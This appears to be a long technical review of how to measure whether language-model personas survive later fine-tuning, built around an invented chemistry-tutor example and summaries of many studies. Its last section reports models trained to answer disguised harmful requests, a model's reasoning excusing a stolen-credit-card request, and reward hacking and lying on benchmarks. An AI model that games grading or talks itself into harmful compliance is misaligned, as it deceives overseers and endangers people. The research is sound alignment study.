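Raw retention divides the students' current score by their earlier one. It needs only two measurements, but it depends on where the scale starts. On a scale from 1 to 5, a fall from 4 to 3 gives 0.75. If the same scale runs from 0 to 4, that fall becomes 3 to 2 and gives 0.67. With Elo ratings, where only differences matter, the fraction is meaningless. The other two measures avoid this problem because subtraction cancels any constant added to every score and division cancels the unit.

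Baseline-corrected retention is the share of the original gain that remains. Installing the tutor persona raised the score by 60 points, and 30 of those remain, so retention is 0.5. If the model had fully reverted to an ordinary assistant, this measure would be 0, whereas raw retention would still be 0.25.

Controlled retention compares the persona model with a plain model after both have had the same chemistry fine-tuning. The persona model scored 60 points higher than the plain model before fine-tuning and 15 points higher afterwards. Fine-tuning alone raised the plain model's score from 20 to 35, perhaps because the chemistry answers show their working and the rubric gives points for that. So half of the 30 points that the persona model seemed to retain may have come from the chemistry answers.

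An owner who only cares what lessons are like for students can use the baseline-corrected figure, since it makes no difference to a student where the good behaviour came from. Anyone who claims that the persona itself survived needs the controlled figure, which isn't always the lowest of the three. If the course had made the plain model curt, with C2 = 10, controlled retention would be 40 / 60, or 0.67.

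The control is harder to get for some kinds of persona than for others. A prompted persona needs little extra work, because C2 is the score of the same fine-tuned model with the instruction left out. For a trained-in character, someone has to repeat the whole fine-tuning run on a model without the character, which may double the training cost. The default assistant persona has no F0, because nobody installed it, so the owner can only report the scores before and after fine-tuning, or raw retention if the scale has a meaningful zero.

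The corrected measures become unstable when the persona barely raised the model's score, because even a small measurement error then changes them a lot. In *EduPersona*, a benchmark of simulated students, the untuned Qwen3 model scored 0.795 for persona consistency, and fine-tuning on the personas raised that to 0.841. If a later course lowered the score to 0.818, raw retention would be 0.97 and baseline-corrected retention 0.50. An error of 0.02 in that last score would change the corrected figure by 0.43. For the DeepSeek model, which went from 0.677 to 0.837, the same error would change it by only about 0.13.

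### What studies of edited facts measure

The measure most similar to a persona retention figure comes from research on knowledge editing, which changes individual facts in a model's weights. In *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Wen and Zhang (2025) edited models to answer, for instance, that Apple developed Windows Mobile 6.5. They then fine-tuned the models on unrelated material and checked which edits remained. Their retention rate is the share of prompts for which the edited answer is the model's top choice, ignoring filler words.

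After supervised fine-tuning of Llama3-8B, the rate depended heavily on the editing method. It was 0.374 for ROME, which locates a fact in one layer and overwrites it there, and 0.634 for ordinary fine-tuning of a single layer. It was 0.815 for MALMEN, which trains a second network to compute the weight changes.

This is raw retention, which is enough here because all three formulas give nearly the same number. Wen and Zhang chose facts that the original model clearly got right, so F0 for the false answer was zero. They kept editing until every edit had worked, so F1 was 1. A model with the same fine-tuning but no edits would presumably almost never credit Apple with Windows Mobile, which puts C2 close to zero too. The cheese preferences that Khursheed and colleagues trained into gpt-oss-20b are a similar case, because the original model rarely picked the listed cheeses. A tutor's patience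 is different, and applying the simple retention rate from fact editing to it would overstate how much of the persona survived.

Wen and Zhang also tracked 100 unedited facts, all of which the model knew at the start. After editing and fine-tuning, Llama3-8B still got about 0.82 of them right, whichever editing method they used. The share had already dropped to about 0.8 during editing, so the final figure does not measure the damage done by fine-tuning. To calculate retention, the final score has to be divided by the score from immediately before the further training.

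A total can also hide changes in individual results. Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2025), in *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, compared edited models before and after fine-tuning in 254 configurations. In one, LoRA training cut the success rate of 1,000 edits to Llama2 from 93.23% to 50.45%, a raw retention of 0.54. In another, full fine-tuning of GPT2-XL raised the success rate from 77.85% to 81.22%, a retention of 1.04. Some edits that had failed began to work after training on unrelated questions. Cheng and colleagues therefore also report a flip ratio, the share of successful edits that later fail, so that new successes can't offset these failures.

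A persona study should also count flips. Say the tutor behaves correctly on 80 of 100 test questions before the course and 70 after. It may have lost 10 behaviours, or lost 25 and gained 15. Raw retention is 0.88 in both cases, but the tutor is much less like the original in the second.

Cheng and colleagues built all four kinds of model that controlled retention requires: untouched, only edited, only fine-tuned, and edited then fine-tuned. They used the unedited models to check that the fine-tuning had worked, and measured the decline only on the edited models. Leaving the unedited models out of that measurement matters little for facts. For personas, researchers could use the same four kinds of model to calculate every figure in the table above.

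Even a good control rests on the assumption that the course changes the tutor's score by as much as it changes the plain model's. The results for unedited facts give reason to doubt this. On GPT-2 XL, editing alone reduced the share of these facts that the model retained to around 80%, and fine-tuning alone left it at a similar level. Doing both also left about 80%, rather than the 60% expected if the losses added up, probably because editing and fine-tuning removed the same weakly held facts.

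Gains can overlap in the same way. If the 15 points that the plain model gained from the course were for setting out its working, the tutor may have had those points already and gained nothing. The persona's own contribution would then be nearer 0.50 than 0.25. The owner can't tell from the totals, but can check which rubric items the plain model improved on and whether the tutor already passed them.

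### Whether the instruction is there

A retention test also has to fix the conditions under which the model answers, starting with whether to include the persona prompt. The test keeps the prompt for a prompted persona and removes it for a character trained into the model.

A system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the conversation, can hide much of what training has changed. In one experiment from *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, researchers trained Qwen3-4B to accept harmful requests, using training data with no system prompt. Without a system prompt, the model's acceptance rate rose from 0% to 100%. With a system prompt telling it to refuse, the rate rose from 0% to 26.2%. Testing only with that prompt would therefore have shown about a quarter of the change.

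The same paper defines "narrowness" as a measure of how far a behaviour depends on its prompt. It is the behaviour's score under the training prompt minus its average score under other prompts, excluding any that explicitly ask for the behaviour. An owner could calculate this before and after the course. If the tutor scores 80 under its usual prompt both times, but its average under other prompts falls from 75 to 40, its narrowness rises from 5 to 40. The persona has come to depend on that prompt, and a test using only that prompt would have shown perfect retention.

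The paper's two-stage experiments give another reason for caution about controls. The researchers first trained a model on one behaviour without a system prompt, then on another behaviour under a specific prompt. The second behaviour spread more widely to other prompts than it did without the earlier training. Averaged over three prompts, this held for every pairing they tested. Earlier training can evidently change how far a new behaviour spreads, so the same fine-tuning may affect a tutor and a plain model differently.

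### Topic

Testing the tutor only on chemistry would leave out most of its work, and testing it only on history could miss damage that appears with the new material. Mukherjee and colleagues provide the most systematic evidence on how behaviour inside the training domain relates to behaviour outside it. They compared the two across five models and two personas, one unsafe and one sycophantic.

They plotted how often each persona appeared on a probit scale, which converts a percentage into the corresponding number of standard deviations on a bell curve (50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 98% about 2). On this scale, the rate in a new domain is roughly a straight-line function of the rate in the trained one:

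z_new = α + β · z_trained

R² was at least 0.9 for all 14 pairs of domains in their main analysis. Predicting a model they had left out of the fit was harder, with a median R² of 0.94 for the sycophantic persona but 0.67 for the unsafe one. When the trained domain was extreme sports and the new one was medicine, the slope β was 0.16 for OLMo-3 and between 0.39 and 0.66 for the other four models.

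If a persona fades along the same kind of line as it spreads, retention will depend on the topic of the test. With invented values of α = −0.5 and β = 0.6, when the rate in the trained domain falls from 98% to 84%, the rate in the new domain falls from about 77% to 54%. Raw retention is then 0.86 in the trained domain and 0.70 in the new one, for the same model after the same training. Mukherjee and colleagues measured how personas spread as models learn them and did not train the personas away again, so the line may not hold in reverse. The possibility is still a good reason to report topics separately.

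They also threw out any evaluation in which a quarter or more of the answers were incoherent or badly repetitive. Such answers show no persona, so counting them as lost persona would confuse a changed character with a broken model. Their frequency is worth reporting separately in a retention study, because a course that makes the tutor incoherent or repetitive is also a problem.

### Dialogue length

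In the ten-turn lesson from *EduPersona*, the best fine-tuned model averaged 0.920 ± 0.042 for persona consistency. GPT-4o, which had only instructions that later disappeared, averaged 0.480 ± 0.262 and fell below 0.50 in the later turns. These scores measure persistence over turns, and there is no F2 because no later training took place.

*Persistent Personas?* uses a method that retention studies could borrow. The researchers had models play eight fictional characters, including the computer HAL 9000 and the vampire Lestat, and generated dialogues of more than 100 rounds. They then cut each dialogue at ten evenly spaced points and placed the resulting histories before a fixed set of test questions. This let them ask the same question after no conversation, a short one and a very long one, without generating a new dialogue each time.

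In dialogues about ordinary tasks, such as travel plans and recipes, fidelity was significantly below its starting level from round 7 onwards. In interviews about the character's own life, it became significantly worse only in the last rounds. The researchers also ran the same kinds of dialogue with models that had no persona, which in effect gives an F0 for every length. By the end, 41% fewer word patterns distinguished the characters' answers from those of the plain models, so the comparison shows that the answers became more like the plain models' as well as how much they changed.

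Fine-tuning can erase an edited fact without restoring the original one. In the Windows Mobile example, the model first answered "Microsoft", then "Apple" after the edit, and "Intel" after fine-tuning. Similarly, if two tutors have the same low F2, one might have become an ordinary assistant while the other gives only curt answers, so it is worth measuring the final model's distance from the original model as well as from the persona.

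Comparing scores at the same turn is necessary but may not be enough, because training can change how a persona develops over a conversation. In Merrill and Srivastava's simulations of public meetings, fine-tuning cut the average drift in how recognisable speakers were from 0.128 to 0.080, although it helped in only 12 of 18 comparisons. In one version of their appeals-court simulation, speakers played by a prompted GPT-OSS-120B became much less recognisable as the session went on (a change of −0.448), while those played by the fine-tuned model became slightly more recognisable (+0.127). If fine-tuning on chemistry changed the tutor's drift this much, testing at the fifth exchange could lead to a different conclusion about whether the persona had survived than testing at the fiftieth.

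### Output format

A persona that is obvious in chat can be hard to detect in other kinds of output. In May 2026, a replication tested the character-trained models of Maiya and colleagues on tasks where the model calls tools and then sends an email. It ran the email's text through the same kind of classifier that had identified the personas in chat.

In chat, the classifier's F1 was 0.94 for Llama, 0.86 for Qwen and 0.91 for Gemma. On the emails, it was between 0.29 and 0.55. Models without character training scored about what guessing would give (0.09) on the emails, so character training still had an effect there, but a much smaller one.

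The emails may have shown more of the character than these figures suggest. The classifier was trained on chat answers and might overlook a sarcastic sentence in a business email. The model may also be less sarcastic when it writes on a user's behalf, as a sarcastic human assistant probably would be. Testing emails written in an ordinary chat would help separate the effect of the tools from the effect of the email format. Whatever the cause, a study that scored these models in chat before further training and in emails afterwards would have found a drop of at least 30 points even if the training had changed nothing.

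The tutor's owner should therefore score each format the product uses and compare the result with that format's earlier score. If the tutor also writes progress reports to parents, its manner in those reports needs a separate F0 and F1.

### Repeats and checkpoints

Some of the difference between two scores is chance. *Do AI Personas Grow?* (2026), which measures how the personalities of language-model agents change after life events, gave agents a Big Five questionnaire (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism) before and after an event, and also twice with no event in between. GPT-5.5's traits moved by an average of 0.100 after an event the agent had reflected on, and by 0.064 with no event. Almost two thirds of the apparent change therefore occurred without an event, so the paper counts only the remaining 0.036.

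Average absolute change is especially prone to this because random increases and decreases add up instead of cancelling out. Scoring the tutor twice before the course begins is an easy way to measure a retention study's own noise floor.

Researchers often try to remove chance from their comparisons. *EduPersona* used the same random seeds for all its models, and *Persistent Personas?* set the temperature to 0, so that a model always picks its most likely next token. This makes models easier to compare, but a single deterministic answer doesn't show how often the tutor would give away the homework answers if a hundred students asked. *Persistent Personas?* also ran every dialogue with its questions in two orders, in case the order affected the results. Fine-tuning itself involves chance, because the order of the training examples depends on a seed. Retraining with two or three seeds shows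 whether a loss of fidelity is typical of the fine-tuning or specific to one run, which repeated tests of a single trained model can't show.

The timing of the measurement matters just as much. Wen and Zhang followed the Windows Mobile edit through fine-tuning. The probability of "Apple" was 0.992 after the edit, 0.297 after 0.4 of an epoch (one pass through the training data), 0.126 after 0.8 and 0.049 after 1.2. At 0.4 of an epoch, "Apple" was still the most likely answer, so the fact would count as fully kept under their retention rate, although its probability had fallen by more than two thirds. By 0.8, it would count as lost. A single measurement at the end would not have shown that most of the drop happened in the first 0.4 of an epoch.

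Checkpoints between stages can also show which kind of training caused a change. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) follows persona vectors, which are directions that researchers can add to a model's activations to strengthen or weaken a trait. Post-training mostly weakened the traits, chiefly during the DPO stage, and RLVR had little further effect. Vectors taken from early in pretraining still steered the finished model, which is evidence that it can still produce the traits when steered. But a tutor that is patient only when steered has lost part of its persona, so a working persona vector can't replace a behavioural score.

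Models also need to have learned similar amounts before their retention can be compared, since a tutor that learned no chemistry could keep its whole persona. Wen and Zhang fine-tuned each model to the same level on the new task rather than for the same number of steps, because some of their models learned more slowly than others.

### What a retention claim should report

A claim that a persona survived further training should come with at least the following:

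- the kind of persona, and whether its instruction was present during the test
- F0, F1, F2 and C2 themselves, so that readers can calculate whichever fraction they need (without C2, the claim should be about the model's behaviour and not about what persona training still contributes)
- the judge and rubric, the number of questions, and how many lost and how many gained the intended behaviour
- separate results for trained and untrained topics, for short and long conversations, and for each output format in use
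- the number of training runs, a retest with no training in between, and a margin of error for the fraction as well as for the scores
- the training data and method, the checkpoint tested, and how much of the new material the model had learned by then

The margin of error has to account for uncertainty in every score used to calculate the fraction. Researchers often estimate it with the bootstrap. They draw a new set of questions at random from the originals, allowing repeats, recalculate the fraction, and do this a thousand times. The middle 95% of the results gives the interval. This interval covers chance variation in the choice of questions but not in training, which has to be measured with the separate runs.

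An adequate claim about the invented tutor might be: "Without its instruction, the trained-in tutor scored 80 before the chemistry course and 50 after two epochs, when it answered 85% of new chemistry questions correctly. An untrained assistant scored 20 before the same course and 35 after it."

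## Whether a model trained on a task can still play a prompted persona

When a tutor persona exists only in the prompt, the direct way to test whether a model retains it is to give the model the same prompt before and after further training and score both sets of answers. Oh, Oh and colleagues (2026) did this for mathematics in *PerMix-RLVR*, training one model in several ways and then measuring both its maths and its role-play.

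### One model, several kinds of maths training

Every version started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small open chat model, and was trained with a memory-saving form of LoRA on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. SFT made three passes over GSM8K's solutions. RLVR made one pass, in which the model wrote eight attempts at each problem and received a reward of 1 for each correct final answer. Oh and colleagues describe the training budgets as matched, but three passes over given solutions are hard to compare with one pass of eight attempts per problem.

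Some versions also had a persona prompt before each problem, drawn at random from 25 personas that included a poet, an airline pilot, a grandmother and Harry Potter. One SFT version with these prompts was trained on the ordinary GSM8K solutions, and another was trained on solutions that GPT-5-mini had rewritten in the persona's voice. The RLVR version with personas, which gives the paper its name, kept the reward for correct answers and added none for staying in character.

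The tests used 16 other personas, including a maths expert, a carpenter and a kindergartener. The accuracy figures below are averages over all 16. The role-play figures come from Oh and colleagues' main measure, PersonaGym's Persona Consistency task, which uses questions about the model's assigned identity.

| Training | GSM8K accuracy | Persona Consistency | Raw retention | Floor-corrected retention |
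|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 83.5% | 3.19 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| SFT | 75.8% | 2.53 | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| SFT, persona prompts, ordinary solutions | 75.2% | 2.88 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| SFT, persona prompts, persona-styled solutions | 78.7% | 3.31 | 1.04 | 1.05 |
| RLVR | 86.1% | 3.06 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| RLVR, persona prompts | 86.4% | 3.41 | 1.07 | 1.10 |

The floor-corrected figure is the ratio of the two consistency scores after subtracting the lowest possible score from each. That lowest score is 1 in the original PersonaGym rubric. Oh and colleagues follow this rubric with newer judges but don't restate the scale.

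Plain SFT reduced both accuracy and persona fidelity. RLVR raised accuracy by 2.6 points but slightly reduced persona fidelity, while persona-mixed RLVR improved both. SFT on persona-styled solutions preserved persona fidelity but lowered accuracy by nearly five points.

Even the floor-corrected column probably overstates the trained models' retention, because a model with no persona prompt would presumably score above 1, and nobody measured how far above. If the base model scored 2 without its prompt, retention would be 0.45 for SFT and 0.89 for RLVR.

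SFT as such does not explain the lost accuracy, because training on the same problems gave quite different results depending on the source of the solutions. Oh and colleagues also used SFT on solutions written by larger models. With solutions from a 70-billion-parameter Llama, accuracy rose to 86.6%, the highest figure in the experiment, while consistency fell to 2.72. With solutions from Qwen3-32B, accuracy was 83.2% and consistency was 3.12.

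GSM8K's solutions are a few lines of arithmetic, and *InstructReplay* (2026) suggests that training on such short answers can make a chat model worse at following instructions. It fine-tuned three models on 9,600 short factual questions and answers. On a separate test of instruction-following, their median reply shrank from 190 words to 20, and the more the replies shrank, the more accuracy tended to fall (a rank correlation of 0.77). One model, asked to write a letter to a friend in lowercase, wrote a single sentence with capitals. A persona prompt is also an instruction about how to respond, so a model that has learned to answer in one flat line will probably follow it less well, although *InstructReplay* did not score personas.

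Mixing in personas didn't help every kind of training. When the larger models wrote their solutions in character, consistency rose from 2.72 to 3.09 with Llama as the teacher, but fell from 3.12 to 3.06 with Qwen and from 3.06 to 2.97 with Gemma.

### How much weight the scores can bear

The consistency scores seem to rest on only 32 ratings per model. Every PersonaGym score in the paper matches a multiple of 1/32 after rounding, as it would if two judges each gave each of the 16 personas one whole-number mark per task. If so, the base model's consistency marks add up to 102 and the RLVR model's to 98, a drop that would result from both judges marking a single persona two points lower.

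Persona-mixed RLVR scores 11 marks above plain RLVR, and plain SFT scores 21 below the base model. Those gaps are harder to attribute to chance, but Oh and colleagues give no margin of error for any of them, and there seems to be no independent replication.

After plain RLVR, the model's scores rose on three of the other four PersonaGym tasks: choosing actions that suit the persona (2.69 to 2.84), explaining those actions (2.59 to 2.66) and Toxicity Control (2.91 to 3.25). Its Linguistic Habits score fell from 2.44 to 2.13, a bigger drop than the one in consistency. The average over all five tasks rose slightly, from 2.76 to 2.79. If these differences are real, the RLVR model still acted like the persona but sounded less like it. The tutor would then be more likely to stop saying "show me your working" than to agree to write homework.

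Plain SFT lowered all five scores, so that decline is the most believable result in the experiment. More surprisingly, SFT on persona-styled solutions lowered the Linguistic Habits score to 2.25, even though it trained the model's manner directly. Either a speaking style learned on arithmetic doesn't carry over to other situations, or the scores are too noisy to tell.

Persona-mixed RLVR did not score higher on every maths test either. On AIME 2024, a much harder competition, it answered 3.8% of problems correctly and plain RLVR answered 5.8%, though the gap is less than one of the test's 30 problems.

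### Steady accuracy under any persona

Oh and colleagues set out to solve a different problem, which is that a model's maths can depend on the persona in its prompt. Their persona stability score is

PSS = lowest accuracy under any persona / highest accuracy under any persona

On MATH500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, the base model got 28.6% right under its worst persona and 46.0% under its best (PSS 0.619). After RLVR the range was 34.0% to 49.6% (PSS 0.675), and after persona-mixed RLVR it was 41.0% to 48.6% (PSS 0.818). The reported PSS values are slightly lower than the worst-to-best ratios of these average accuracies, perhaps because the researchers calculated PSS for each test run and then averaged the results.

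The owner of an AI chemistry tutor would want this stability, since students need correct chemistry whatever the tutor's manner. But a model can get a perfect PSS of 1 by ignoring its persona prompt, because the score requires a lazy character to do as well as an expert. Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy on MATH500 ranged from 67.5%, when the prompt told it to be "dumb and lazy", to 72.6%.

In the controlled experiment, SFT on ordinary solutions with persona prompts produced the most stable version on MATH500, at 0.880, among those trained without a teacher model. Its training data paired every persona prompt with an answer that didn't reflect the persona, and its consistency score was well below the base model's.

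One sample problem is to find the distance between two points on a grid. When the base model was told it was a kindergartener, it replied that its teacher had only taught it the numbers 1 to 10. This is a good answer for a kindergartener, although a maths checker marks it wrong. After plain SFT, the model worked out the correct distance in textbook prose.

*Principled Personas* (2025) looks for this variation by testing whether a persona's accuracy rises with the education level in its description. The relation was mostly not significant for the Qwen models and the smaller models of other families. A model with a perfect stability score would necessarily fail this test, because its accuracy would not vary with the persona's education level.

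Fine-tuning a model on a task can leave a persona prompt with little effect, and whether that counts as damage depends on the prompt's purpose. *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (2026) fine-tuned five open models with LoRA on exam answers that people had graded, with about 3,900 answers in the largest set. Before training, a prompt telling a model to be a strict examiner could raise its average error by as much as 20 points. After training, the same prompt hardly changed the marks. The paper presents this as a repair, and it is one for grading, but it is a loss for a school that wants the model to act as a strict examiner.

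### The style-filter argument

It isn't obvious why rewarding correct answers should change how a model plays a persona, since the checker scores only the final answer. Oh and colleagues derive one possible reason from RLVR's objective, which is to maximise the average reward minus a KL penalty of strength β for moving away from the original model.

The optimal policy for that objective multiplies the original probability of each correct answer by e^(1/β), then rescales all the probabilities so that they add up to 1.

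Now sort the answers to one problem by style. If the original model answers correctly with probability μ when it uses a given style, the total probability of that style gets multiplied by

μ · e^(1/β) + (1 − μ) = 1 + (e^(1/β) − 1)μ

before rescaling. The factor depends only on how often the style leads to a correct answer. In this sense the reward filters styles by competence.

Suppose a model uses a textbook style half the time, with μ = 0.8, and a storytelling style the other half, with μ = 0.4. At β = 0.5, e^(1/β) is about 7.39, so the factors are 1 + 6.39 × 0.8 = 6.11 and 1 + 6.39 × 0.4 = 3.56. The textbook style's share rises from 0.50 to 6.11 / 9.67, or about 0.63. A weaker penalty increases both factors, and as β approaches 0 their ratio approaches 0.8 to 0.4, so the textbook style's share approaches about 0.67 and the storytelling style's share never falls below a third.

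A style disappears in the limit only if it never produces a correct answer and another style does. An example is the style of a kindergartener who hasn't learned this yet.

(If β is exactly 0, any policy that always answers correctly is optimal in any style, and the formula no longer selects one.)

The same algebra shows why stability can rise without the model ignoring either persona. If two personas answer 80% and 40% of questions correctly, their PSS is 0.5. After training under both prompts at β = 0.5, the optimal policy would answer 97% and 83% correctly, raising the PSS to 0.86, because the weaker persona has more room to improve.

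On GSM8K the filter has only small differences in accuracy to select on, since the base model's accuracy ranged from 81.1% to 84.9% across the 16 personas. Two equally common styles with accuracies that far apart would end up with shares of about 51% and 49%, even in the limit. Styles may differ more on individual problems than personas do on average, but the argument fits a small loss of persona much better than a large one.

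Separate evidence suggests that reinforcement learning changes a model's manner as well as its accuracy. Qwen3 models can answer with or without visible reasoning, and *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) trained three sizes of them with reasoning switched off. As accuracy rose, the answers grew longer and more like those of the reasoning mode. Internal activations moved 56% of the way towards the reasoning mode in the largest model, and 40% and 21% in the smaller two. None of these models had a persona to keep, so the result supports the mechanism but does not show its effect on personas.

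The argument explains persona mixing less well. Oh and colleagues suggest that plain RLVR tunes the filter only for the styles a model uses without a persona prompt, so a prompted persona brings out styles that the training never adjusted, whereas persona mixing covers those styles too. Taken literally, though, the argument implies that training under persona prompts should also filter out the ways a character fails, making characters more competent than they ought to be. Accuracy under the worst persona did rise, yet so did consistency.

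Oh and colleagues accept that role-play falls outside the formal scope of their theory, because what counts as a good answer depends on the persona. The KL penalty might be a simpler explanation for why the model kept the persona, though not for why it did better than the base model. In persona-mixed training, the penalty compares the model with the original under persona prompts, which would keep its in-character behaviour close to the original's.

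Oh and colleagues' sample answers to the distance problem are less clear-cut than their commentary suggests. The plain RLVR model talks about toy cars in a child's voice, uses the Pythagorean theorem and stops at √117, which is not in simplest form. The persona-mixed model uses the distance formula, then has a friend explain how to turn √117 into 3√13. Oh and colleagues see this as more authentic because the difficult knowledge comes from someone else. But the child also recites the formula unaided, and the base model, which gave up on the problem, arguably portrayed a kindergartener most faithfully.

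### Reasoning models as role-players

Before the controlled experiment, Oh and colleagues compared two released models prompted to play kindergarteners on MATH500 problems. A judge preferred Llama 3.1 8B in 50.2% of pairs and Qwen3-32B, which went through RLVR, in 33.0%; the rest were ties. The models come from different companies and differ in size, pretraining data and every later stage of training, so RLVR is only one of many possible causes of the gap.

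Released models can respond very differently to the same persona. *The Librarian Who Refused to Code* (2026) gave programming tasks to models with a librarian persona in the prompt. The persona suppressed code in a fifth of cases on Claude Opus, while GPT-5.5 effectively ignored it. The paper lists several explanations that would fit this result, including more role-play training and a stronger priority for instructions, but leaves open which is correct.

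The broadest comparison has the same weakness. Feng, Dou and Kong (2025), in *Reasoning Does Not Necessarily Improve Role-Playing Ability*, tested 24 models, all now old, on six role-play benchmarks and concluded that models optimised for reasoning are unsuitable for role-play. They also asked 17 ordinary models to think step by step before answering in character, which tended to lower scores on four of the benchmarks and raise them on the other two. From a sample of the failures, they concluded that the model divided its attention between reasoning and acting, and that the formal style of the reasoning carried over into the character's lines.

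Their tables allow one comparison that comes close to a before-and-after test, between Llama 3.3 70B Instruct and the version that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, made by training it on the reasoning of its R1 model. Across 21 sub-tests, the reasoning version scored higher on ten, lower on ten and the same on one. The results split mainly by language, with the reasoning version scoring higher on eight of 11 English tests and lower on eight of ten Chinese ones. On the Chinese benchmark CharacterEval, it scored lower on all 12 dimensions, including fluency, which looks more like weaker Chinese than a weaker ability to play a character.

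The largest English gains also need careful interpretation. On questions about a character's style, the score rose from 63.7% to 87.8%, but the original model reached 89.2% when told to think step by step, so the gain may come from reasoning before the answer rather than the further training. On recognising a character's motives, step-by-step thinking lowered the original model's score from 65.2% to 62.7%, and the reasoning version scored only 51.9%. This is the best sign in these tables of a loss caused by training, but the test uses multiple-choice questions to measure understanding of a character rather than the ability to speak as one.

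Some later work suggests that the kind of reasoning matters more than whether a model reasons at all. *Thinking in Character* (2025) adapts reasoning to the role, on the view that reasoning methods built for logic suit role-play badly. *MIMESIS* (2026) trains models to simulate the users of other AI systems. One version that had stopped reasoning before it answered scored 36.0 on the paper's MISTAKES test, and switching the reasoning setting back on made no difference. A version trained on examples of reasoning scored 63.0. The two versions had different training data, so reasoning may not explain the whole gap, but it evidently did not interfere with simulating a person.

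Reasoning training can also leave a model easier to influence. *AntiPaSTO* (2026) took checkpoints from each training stage of OLMo-3, an open model family, and measured how well changing their internal activations steered their answers. In the branch trained for reasoning, the steering score fell from 4.2 after SFT to 1.2 after DPO, then rose to 6.4 after reinforcement learning for correctness. In the branch trained for chat and safety, it fell from 1.8 to 0.6 and then to 0.3. This is evidence against a general rule that rewarding correct answers makes a model rigid, though it comes from only one model family, and steering activations is not the same as prompting a persona.

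### Losses from other kinds of training

A prompted persona can become less steady after training that has nothing to do with reasoning or character. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* fine-tuned four large models, including GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, on ordinary, secure code as a control for its experiments with harmful data. Before and after this training, each model answered 30 questions about morality in each of 100 prompted roles, ten times per question.

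The repeatability of the answers fell by 60% on average. Repeatability is the inverse of the typical spread between repeats, so a fall of that size means the spread became two and a half times as wide. When the ten ratings differed, they spanned only one point on a six-point scale in about two thirds of cases. Training on good medical advice, with gentler settings, cut repeatability by 26% in each of two Qwen models.

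This doesn't look like general damage, because GPT-4o still returned the right number from a lookup table all 300 times after training on secure code. On a personality questionnaire, its roles stayed about as different from one another as before (a change of 1%), while repeatability fell by 57%. So GPT-4o still played distinct characters but answered less consistently as each one. Lower repeatability doesn't necessarily mean lower fidelity, because answers can vary around the right value. But the tutor's owner could see such a change in lessons if two students asked the same question and were treated differently.

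Training that pushes one point of view has a more worrying effect. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) used questions about everyday decisions that people from different cultures might answer differently, such as whether to put personal choice or the group first. They trained GPT-4.1 mini, a Llama 3.1 model and a Gemma 4 model to favour one side, then told them to answer according to the other.

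At the start of training, the models could take either side when instructed. As training went on, they increasingly gave the trained side's answer whichever side the prompt asked for. In terms of the style filter, the opposing view is a style that is never rewarded. The ability to take either side declined with SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning from human preferences, including on topics left out of training. The decline was greater with a weaker KL penalty at the same number of steps.

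Dierking and colleagues then tested whether the models were refusing to take the other side or had lost the ability to do so. They showed a model two answers and asked which one expressed the view in question. On most questions where steering failed, the model could also no longer identify the matching answer, so refusal explained only a small part of the loss. Further fine-tuning on these recognition questions alone restored much of the models' ability to follow the instruction, but mostly did not change the default opinions they had after the earlier training.

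The decline came later in free-form answers, and some models that no longer picked the opposing option could still argue for it. A multiple-choice test may therefore overstate the loss in ordinary conversation, at least early in training.

A chemistry course isn't meant to teach a point of view, but one made up of full solutions favours giving answers over holding them back, and the tutor's prompt asks for the opposite. The tutor's owner can use the recognition test to find out what went wrong. If the fine-tuned model can still identify which of two replies the tutor would give but doesn't write it, a firmer prompt might be enough. If it can't tell them apart, one probably won't help much.

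## Whether a trained-in character survives later training

If the tutor's character is in the weights, the damage from later fine-tuning on chemistry should depend on what that training rewards. Training on chemistry explanations is neutral towards the tutor's rule against completing homework on request, but rewarding the model for completing homework trains it to break that rule. Studies of whether characters survive have used both kinds of training, and some have used later training that supports the character, so their main results are hard to compare directly.

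### Rewarding a model for breaking its rules

Khursheed and colleagues tested training that works against a character. They taught gpt-oss-20b the character's five rules in three versions, which differ mainly in the reason for following them. The bare version gives no reason. The assigned version says that the model must follow the rules because its constitution assigns them, and that this is a complete reason. In the value-grounded version, loyalty to America is the reason for the other four rules. For instance, the model should refuse dangerous requests because the world won't adopt American AI that it can't trust.

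The researchers trained each version on about 25 million tokens of synthetic documents, then used SFT on roughly 5,100 questions and answers (two fifths of them about the constitution), followed by reinforcement learning. When the researchers later asked the models why they had picked a cheese or a company, the assigned version's answers cited its constitution and the value-grounded version's answers cited American interests.

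Training was less effective at instilling other parts of the character. Reward hacking means getting credit for a task by exploiting how it is graded. The character-trained models did this less than the original on School of Reward Hacks, a set of short written tasks that reveal a flaw in their grading, such as a thank-you note scored by counting words like "grateful". But on one coding benchmark they hacked about as often as the original. Their rate of lying on MASK, an honesty benchmark, fell during the first two stages of training and returned almost to its old level in the third. A later test could hardly show whether the honesty gain lasted, because so little of it remained after the third stage.

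Khursheed and colleagues then rewarded the models for answering harmful requests disguised in one particular way, and penalised them for answering plainly worded ones. The original model's rate of harmful answers to disguised requests rose from 8% to 82% in 60 steps. The character-trained models reached 60% after 60 steps and had caught up by 120. In other runs, a judge kept rewarding the models for following the constitution on some of the other prompts. This slowed the change further, but the rate still reached 65% by the end.

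A model trained on a constitution without the rule against harm resisted about as well, so the slower start didn't come specifically from that rule. Perhaps the rest of the character offers some protection, or a model that has been through several extra rounds of training is slower to pick up something new.

Retention fractions describe these results poorly. Before this training, the original model avoided a harmful answer to 92% of the disguised requests, so the character could improve on it by at most 8 points. After 60 steps, the character-trained models avoided harmful answers 40% of the time and the original 18%, a gap of 22 points. Controlled retention would be at least 22 / 8, or 2.75, at 60 steps and about 0 at 120. A value of 2.75 is impossible for a share, and it arises because the original model started near the ceiling, which hid most of the character's effect until training lowered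 both models' scores. For a trait like this, it is better to report how both models change during training.

All three versions of the constitution state that "a harmful request stays harmful however it is phrased or presented". This line was meant to stop the character-trained models from justifying compliance, as they usually did, on the grounds that their rules didn't cover the request. One model's reasoning nevertheless treated a request about stolen credit cards as acceptable because the crime put nobody's life in danger. The value-grounded models produced reasoning that dismissed their rule about as often as the other models did, and in much the same way.

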